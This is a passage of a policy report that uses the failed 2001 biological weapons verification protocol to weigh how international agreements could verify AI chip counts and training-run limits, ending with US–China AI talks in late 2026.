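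The first objection was that the protocol would not detect cheating. By the American government's count, the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. States would declare only a fraction of their sites, and inspectors would visit only a fraction of those. Suppose a country has 5,000 capable sites and declares 50. Seven visits a year would reach at most 0.14% of the capable sites, and the country could make weapons at one of the 4,950 undeclared sites, which inspectors would not visit. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

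Stricter inspections would not have satisfied him either. The United States had considered the most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Lacey had explained at the hearing that a violator could clean up before the inspectors arrived or offer a legitimate explanation for whatever they found.

Mahley's second concern was biodefence, where the United States had the largest declared programme. If states could leave some biodefence sites out of their declarations, a violator could hide weapons work at an undeclared site, but if they had to declare everything, they might reveal how they planned to protect themselves.

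The third concern was protecting company secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal how much a firm expects to sell, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. A company could restrict what inspectors saw, but Mahley feared that rivals or hostile governments would then treat its caution as a sign of guilt.

### Visits as a deterrent

Many of the replies accept that visits would often miss a weapons programme. Shortly before the rejection, Rosenberg argued in *Allergic Reaction* that the United States was applying the wrong test. In American usage, a treaty is verifiable if inspectors would very probably detect a violation before it became a military threat. The protocol was meant to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could pursue and to make cheating harder, and nobody had promised that it would meet the American test.

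She cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, on how declarations and visits might hinder a secret weapons programme. A government would like to hide the programme in a commercial plant because the plant gives it a reason to buy equipment and nutrients. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would probably move the work to a secret site. That would be more expensive, and harder to explain if a spy or a defector exposed it.

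Suppose a visit exposes one in ten weapons sites and never accuses an innocent one. A site that passes is then only slightly less suspicious, because passing multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9. The Americans were therefore right that a clean visit would give little assurance. The chance of exposure might still deter a government, but it would be small. With a 3.6% chance of a random visit each year, a weapons site would have only a 0.36% chance of being exposed that year.

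The case for deterrence therefore depends mainly on the other measures and on how cautious the violator is. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador who spoke at the same hearing as Lacey, thought that potential violators would overestimate what the United States could detect. Some governments may, but that is a weak basis for a treaty, since a government that got through a few visits undetected might stop fearing detection.

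John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, argued in November 2001 that the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor" by appearing to certify their good behaviour. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, reply that violators would probably not join, because the protocol would increase their risk of exposure. If so, inspectors would spend their time in countries that had nothing to hide, which weakens the case for the protocol. But a convention member that refused the protocol would attract suspicion, which would itself be useful information.

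The two sides also disagreed about how many sites mattered. Pearson and colleagues cite national surveys in which Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. Mahley's count of thousands is compatible with these figures because he included every site that could do forbidden work, while the surveys included only those the protocol would cover. The shorter list would have made it practical to check whether declarations were correct, but would have done much less to show that they were complete.

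Rosenberg's most damaging point is that the United States helped create the protocol's weaknesses. It insisted on exempting many biodefence sites, banning sampling during visits and letting the host control access, and it opposed declaring production plants other than vaccine plants. It then complained that the protocol was weak and did not cover every relevant site. This criticism of American conduct is fair, but it does not refute Mahley's claim that even a much stronger protocol would have failed.

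### The trial visits

Pearson and colleagues list 11 practice visits that other states reported between 1996 and 2000, at sites including vaccine plants, drug companies and two biodefence facilities. Rosenberg counts 12, half of which involved more than one country or foreign observers. She says the conclusion each time was that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that the hosts could protect confidential information.

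The United States submitted no official trials. Mahley told the hearing that the government had held no official practice visits at American drug companies, partly because a company that volunteered would have to let its competitors read the results. His explanation is reasonable, but without those visits the government had little direct evidence from American companies for its fears about their secrets.

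The foreign trials are much better evidence about secrecy than about detection. The hosts had volunteered, and there is no sign that any of them was hiding weapons work. The trials could therefore show whether visitors understood a plant and whether its managers felt exposed, but not how often a team would find a well-hidden programme. Measuring that would have required one team to disguise forbidden work, or a harmless imitation of it, while another looked for it.

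Experience with chemical inspections also weakened the argument about secrets. In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress that these inspections had not cost the United States sensitive information, and that he expected the same protection under a biological protocol. Pearson and colleagues add that the US Food and Drug Administration already carried out some 22,000 inspections a year, compared with a maximum of seven under the protocol. That comparison is better evidence against a complaint about the burden on industry than against one about secrecy, because FDA inspections do not bring foreign nationals into the plant.

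### Industry, Russia and technology transfer

Pressure from drug companies, a common explanation for the American rejection of the protocol, probably made rejection easier but does not explain why the United States refused even to keep negotiating. The industry had opposed routine visits during the talks, and it had reason to worry, since an unusual strain or a production method can be worth a great deal. But Rosenberg reports that European companies, some of them parts of the same multinationals, helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol. She thinks American officials encouraged industry's objections and used them to cover their own, and that the new Bush administration was hostile to arms control treaties in general.

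Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. He blames the mandate agreed in 1994, which included every country's aims because it needed every country's consent. Russia used it to propose defining the convention's terms and setting the quantity of each microbe that would count as legitimate. A state below those limits would have been presumed innocent whatever it intended. Western governments suspected that Russia was still running a weapons programme and wanted legal cover for it.

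Many developing countries wanted help with laboratories and vaccine plants. Iran, India, Pakistan and China also proposed letting an expert panel overrule a state that refused to export biological equipment. The exporter might have had to reveal secret intelligence about the buyer to defend its refusal. The same proposal would have abolished the Australia Group, in which like-minded countries coordinate their export controls. The chairman's text did not go that far, but Ward expected its opponents to withhold consent until they got more.

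Other accounts make failure look less certain. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, reports that around 50 countries, nearly all those taking part, had accepted the text as a basis for finishing the talks. Even Iran said it was ready to discuss the text. But some diplomats suspected that certain delegations had endorsed it only because they expected the United States to block it. Six subjects were still open, including definitions, investigations and exports. The American decision ended the talks, and nobody can know whether they would otherwise have succeeded.

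American officials disagreed about whether the Clinton administration would also have rejected the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought it probably would have. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the Clinton administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol.

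The other countries could have adopted a protocol without the United States but chose not to. Rissanen reports that many diplomats thought it would be meaningless without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the Americans did, which would have left the protocol's supporters with only each other to inspect.

### How chemical inspectors manage

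The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Yet international inspectors regularly visit chemical companies. Leonard used this example to dispute Lacey's claim that the biological convention was hard to verify because it depended on intent.

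The chemical convention's ban covers every toxic chemical, but its routine checks rely on three lists of chemicals and on quantities. For example, a plant that makes a chemical on the second list must be declared if it produces more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. Inspectors can compare the declaration with the plant's equipment, records and samples without having to judge anyone's intent.

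Mahley argued that the model used for chemical inspections could not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. Pearson and colleagues answer that he exaggerated how much chemical inspections cover. A plant does not have to be declared if it could make a listed chemical but doesn't. For 2000, the inspectors planned to visit 38% of the sites that handled chemicals on the second list, 8% of those on the third, and only 0.1% of other organic chemical plants.

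Pearson and colleagues are right that chemical inspections leave large gaps, but biological weapons are still harder to verify. Inspectors can try to trace the tonnes of ingredients needed for a chemical arsenal, whereas a state can grow a biological arsenal from a vial. Leonard, who supported the protocol, agreed that biological weapons were much more difficult to verify. Purpose-based bans are therefore compatible with inspections if the forbidden activity usually requires something inspectors can count or measure.

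Even then, inspectors can miss a determined violator. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction. International investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

### The working group created in 2022

In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group, open to all of them, to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The group covers compliance and verification, among other subjects, and may propose legally binding measures. The members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

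The group works by consensus, as the earlier negotiators did. In December 2024 it failed to agree on new bodies for scientific review and international cooperation, which are less contentious than inspections. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. As of December 2026 the convention still has no verification protocol and no inspectors. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

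### Testing the parallel with chips

The American argument of 2001 can be restated as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly all uses of the equipment are legitimate.
2. The equipment does not show what it is being used for.
3. Close inspection would expose secrets.
4. The sites that matter are too numerous and too easy to hide.
5. Forbidden work leaves no record that an outsider can check later.
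6. Inspections therefore cannot give much confidence that a state is complying.

The first two premises apply to chips at least as well as to fermenters. Making a biological weapon requires a deadly strain, which can leave traces that a laboratory could identify from a swab, but a computation leaves no such traces.

The third premise also holds for AI, and the possible loss is larger. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn something from the size of a tank, but a visitor with access to an AI company's servers might leave with the entire model. However, AI companies could have a better safeguard than a plant manager, who can only cover equipment or close a door. The isolated second cluster described earlier, if somebody builds it, would release only a verdict.

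Mahley's dilemma over biodefence applies almost unchanged to the supercomputers of weapons laboratories, which an agreement would have to either exempt or inspect.

The parallel begins to fail at the fourth premise. Few companies make leading AI chips, and chips cannot be grown in a tank as microbes can. A training run that needs 10,000 of them draws about 7 megawatts for the chips alone. Most of these chips are in a few countries, above all the United States and China, so inspectors, unlike those under the biological protocol, would spend most of their time where a large violation would be most likely.

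Counting inputs has helped even in biology. In the 1990s UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow microbes, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. The inspectors worked backwards from this quantity, which Iraq's declared purpose could not explain. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, some of them at a plant it had described as an animal feed factory. A verifier could investigate missing chips in the same way, and chips are easier to count than growth medium.

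This advantage depends on the banned computation being large. The protein model described earlier needed only 64 chips for about eight days, which thousands of organisations could manage. A ban on such models would face much the same problem as Mahley's list of laboratories. A finished model of any size is also as easy to hide as a vial of bacteria. Smuggling makes the chip count less reliable too. By Epoch AI's central estimate, enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to fill 66 halls of 10,000 each.

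The fifth premise is false for recorded computations. Recomputation can check what a cluster did last March if the operator committed to a record at the time, whereas a second fermentation run can show only that a plant is able to make vaccine, not that it did so in March. For unrecorded work, a verifier would be no better off than an inspector examining a clean fermenter.

The conclusion that inspections give little confidence therefore applies to small models and to bans on a purpose that the records do not show, but not to large training runs on known clusters. An agreement on chips could keep a purpose-based ban, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but routine checks would have to use quantities such as chip-hours or FLOP.

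Some of the political difficulties also apply to AI. The Americans wanted a protocol that would catch violators, while the protocol's supporters wanted it to make violations harder, so no trial visit could have settled the argument. Negotiators on AI would do better to agree early on what chance of detection is good enough, and then test whether inspections achieve it against teams that try to cheat. The tests should include some of the companies that would have to accept the inspections, because foreign trials did little to reassure the US government about American firms.

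A chip agreement would also have to deal with exports. China could reasonably ask why it should open its data centres while the United States refuses to sell it the best accelerators, much as Iran and others challenged the Australia Group. The United States could answer that more chips would make cheating easier. Ward's history suggests that negotiators should settle how far export controls are part of the bargain before the technical talks begin, because otherwise any state with a veto can hold up the inspections to get better trade terms.

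## What different agreements can rely on

A government that fears a rival's next AI model could ask the rival to promise to do without advanced chips, own fewer of them, use certain sites only for serving models, train no model above a certain size, or keep its chips out of weapons design. Checking these promises takes very different evidence.

| Rule | Is location enough? | Workload evidence needed | Main violation left open | Readiness |
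|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay out of a country | Yes, for chips the verifier knows about | None | Diversion and undeclared chips | Inspections could start now, remote checks are in early use |
| A state's total stays under a cap | Yes, if the count is complete | None | Undeclared chips | Counting could start now, but no full register exists |
| A named site only serves models | No | The kind of computation, throughout the year | Misuse, especially small training jobs | Small tests and prototypes |
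| No training run exceeds a set size | No | The kind and amount of computation at every large site, and which jobs belong together | Undeclared chips, and misuse split across sites | Some parts tested, full system only designed |
| No chips serve a given purpose, such as weapons design | No | Models, inputs and outputs, and often people's plans | Misuse | No workable method for secret sites |

A rule that keeps chips out of a country is the easiest to check, because finding a chip there proves a violation. Some of the evidence is available without entering the country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs records for imports that exceed what a region's declared sites need, and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. It also lists ways around these checks, such as shell companies, older chips and domestically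 made chips.

Such a rule would not stop people in that country from renting chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that remote access "has been curtailed", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But that month's American rule still allows rentals below its threshold.

A cap on a state's total chips requires a much more complete count. Suppose the cap is one million H100s and the register misses 3% of the chips. At the $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second this report assumes for an H100, those 30,000 chips could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 96 days. The error in the count must therefore be smaller than the number of chips needed for a violation. Wasil and colleagues' methods include chip factory inspections, which would let a verifier compare production with declarations.

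Scher and Thiergart would enforce a limit on the size of training runs by checking only the sites powerful enough for a large run. But several weaker sites might train one model together. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have the same computing power as one site with 100,000, so Scher and Thiergart think a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

To help enforce rules about purpose, Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI models to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would not help with weapons simulations, which are ordinary programs that do not interpret requests, and an operator could evade it by running a different model.

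### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares that a site with 100,000 accelerators only serves models, and that the agreement forbids training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. This is about 16 times the 70-billion-weight run used as an example so far. With every chip delivering $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in practice, the forbidden run takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

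or about 29 days. On a tenth of the chips it takes about 290 days.

An inspector who came every 30 days and looked only at what was running could miss a 29-day run that used all of a site's chips. But the site would have to stop serving its customers for a month, and they would notice. Using a tenth of the chips is more attractive to a cheater, because the other 90% can keep doing their declared work.

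To find the slower run, the verifier could pick a chip and a moment at random and establish what the chip was doing then, from a power recording or by rerunning its logged work. Each check has a 10% chance of landing on the forbidden run. Weekly checks would almost certainly find it eventually, since the chance of missing it 41 times in a row is about 1%, but they would take ten weeks on average, by which time the run would be a quarter complete. Daily checks would have a 95% chance of finding it within 29 days, when the run would be a tenth complete.

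These figures assume that the operator gets no warning and that a check always detects training. If a check detects training only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. False alarms would be manageable at this pace, since even the telemetry classifier's 3% rate would cause only about one a month.

Faster chips shorten both versions of the run. The right-hand column of the table assumes chips four times as fast.

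| Chips used for the forbidden run | At $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second each | At $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 72 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2 years |

After such an upgrade, one check a day would have only a 52% chance of catching the run that uses a tenth of the chips before that run was a tenth complete. The verifier would need about four checks a day to do as well as before. An agreement could allow for this by basing the number of checks on computing power instead of time, for example one check for every $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that the site can perform. That is one check a day with the original chips, and the rate would rise automatically when the operator installed better ones.

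Good records would let the verifier check a day's work months later, but by then the operator might have finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues want verification to be reliable and early enough to detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

The verifier also has to account for nearly all of the site's capacity. The forbidden run needs 69 million chip-hours, about 8% of what the site supplies in a year. Energy readings alone could leave at least 41% of a site's capacity unexplained, enough to complete the run in 71 days. In the most favourable case Kimpson and colleagues calculated, with 5.9% unexplained, the run would take 16 months.

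### Chips outside the declaration

Suppose the same state also has 10,000 chips in an undeclared building. The verifier could account for every second of computing on the 100,000 declared chips without error, and the forbidden run would still finish in the undeclared building after 290 days. Ten thousand chips are about 1.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

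A clean result at the declared site can become less informative as the checks there improve. If the checks are perfect, only violators using hidden chips will pass. If half of all violators would use hidden chips, a clean result then halves the odds of a violation. But once states learn how good the checks are, nearly every violator will use hidden chips, and a clean result will hardly change the odds. The checks are still worthwhile because they force a violator to acquire, power and conceal thousands of chips. But a verifier that reports only on declared sites should not present its results as evidence about the whole state.

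Hidden chips need not do all the forbidden work either, since the declared ones could generate the answers for reinforcement learning.

A verifier can look for hidden sites directly. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared satellite images promising, because computing produces a lot of heat that is hard to mask. Power consumption is another clue. To avoid detection, a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its power use would be harder to notice.

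Registering chips at the factory, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would make such searches less important, but it works better for chips made after tracking begins than for those already sold. A state planning to cheat could stockpile chips before signing, so the first count might matter more than any later one.

### Fewer chips or better checks

One response to these difficulties is to limit the amount of hardware instead of verifying how it is used. Limiting the number of chips reduces the capacity to run forbidden programs, however clever the chips' owners are. Inspectors can count chips with existing methods, and a state that wants to exceed the limit has to move equipment and build power connections, not just change software. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rests partly on this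 reasoning, although it would let existing AI services continue under verification.

For hardware limits alone to make a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP take ten years, an entire country could have only about 800 chips of the kind in the example. A hospital network and a few universities might want more than that. Few governments would agree to lose nearly all their AI services, which is a strong reason for the treaty's exception.

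The argument for verifying workloads starts with that loss. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls on more than a dozen countries affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. If a seller could verify what exported chips were doing, it might sell many more without giving up the security the controls are meant to provide. Harack and colleagues' observation that computing power is finite also supports this approach. The 100,000-chip site could keep serving its customers as long as its operator could account for the chips.

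The main weakness is that the technology is not yet reliable against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around checks based on chips, network taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a secure module in less than two years. Such modules are still mostly proposals, though that may be due to a lack of money as much as technical difficulty. Scher and Thiergart also argue that access can often replace missing technology. If a state lets inspectors live at the site and examine its code, the sensors don't have to be perfect, but the state has to accept much more intrusion.

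Counting chips and checking their workloads complement each other. Putting a million chips into ten large sites instead of 200 small ones cuts the number of buildings that need taps, guards and second clusters by a factor of 20. It also makes any chip found elsewhere suspicious, so possession alone provides some of the evidence it does for enriched uranium. States should probably rely on chip counts for their most important promises and use workload checks as a supplement until those checks have withstood attempts to defeat them.

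### Whistleblowers and other weak evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could provide some assurance with little preparation and are among the few methods that could expose an undeclared building.

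The United States already pays people to report financial crimes. Wasil and colleagues describe a programme that gives them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Someone who reports a secret government training run takes a much greater risk, because the state she accuses also controls the police and the border. A treaty would need to offer protection abroad as well as money. Wasil and colleagues add that a state might prevent its staff from contacting the verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews to get around this.

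Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know about a forbidden run. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. The 1% is invented, but the effect of group size explains why Wasil and colleagues list a small organisation as a way to evade whistleblowers. AI agents could make whistleblowing less effective by letting fewer people run a large project.

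Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in eight. But a small, loyal team working underground beside a power plant might defeat whistleblowers, interviews, satellite images and power records at once. A verifier that multiplied the four miss rates would then be far too confident. Wasil and colleagues recommend practice evasions as future work, and these could measure the combined miss rate.

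An anonymous tip or an odd customs record rarely proves a violation, so its value depends on whether the agreement lets inspectors quickly visit an undeclared building. Without that right, the verification layers would mostly produce suspicions that the accused state could ignore.

### Military sites

There is a good case for relying on neither location nor workload checks at a weapons laboratory, where inspectors cannot read the programs and AI is already part of the permitted work. A promise that such a site avoids weapons design would make no sense, since its job is to design and maintain weapons. Negotiators who pretended to have verified the site would repeat the mistake that the Americans saw in the biological protocol, of making a violator look compliant.

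The alternative is to assume that an exempt site uses all its hardware for training. At the rate used above, El Capitan could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 65 days. If the agreement exempts it, a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP does not effectively bind the United States, regardless of what inspectors find elsewhere. A limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP would be more credible because El Capitan would need about 1.8 years to reach it, but it would also permit much larger models at every other site. The parties could instead give each state the same exempt capacity and count all of it as training.

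This makes the risk visible but does not remove it. The agreement would still need to cap the site's computing power, and each state would depend on its own intelligence agencies to learn what happened inside.

### US–China talks in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no international agreement under which states declare what their AI chips are used for and let others check. The United States and China have come closest to discussing the subject, but their published commitments concern other matters.

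The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to a commerce ministry statement in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Bessent said they would share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these commitments involves declaring or inspecting chips.

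Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

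TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a targeting program performs the same computation whether an officer studies its recommendation or approves it without looking. President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rules of this kind may reduce the risk of accidents if both sides want to follow them, but chip readings could not show that either side was complying.

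The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the round took place, and no result appears to be public. As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were about to meet for a fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to share. Such a channel needs no inspectors, and each government chooses what to reveal about its side's chips. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the limited results of September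 might already be close to the most that US-China relations could support.
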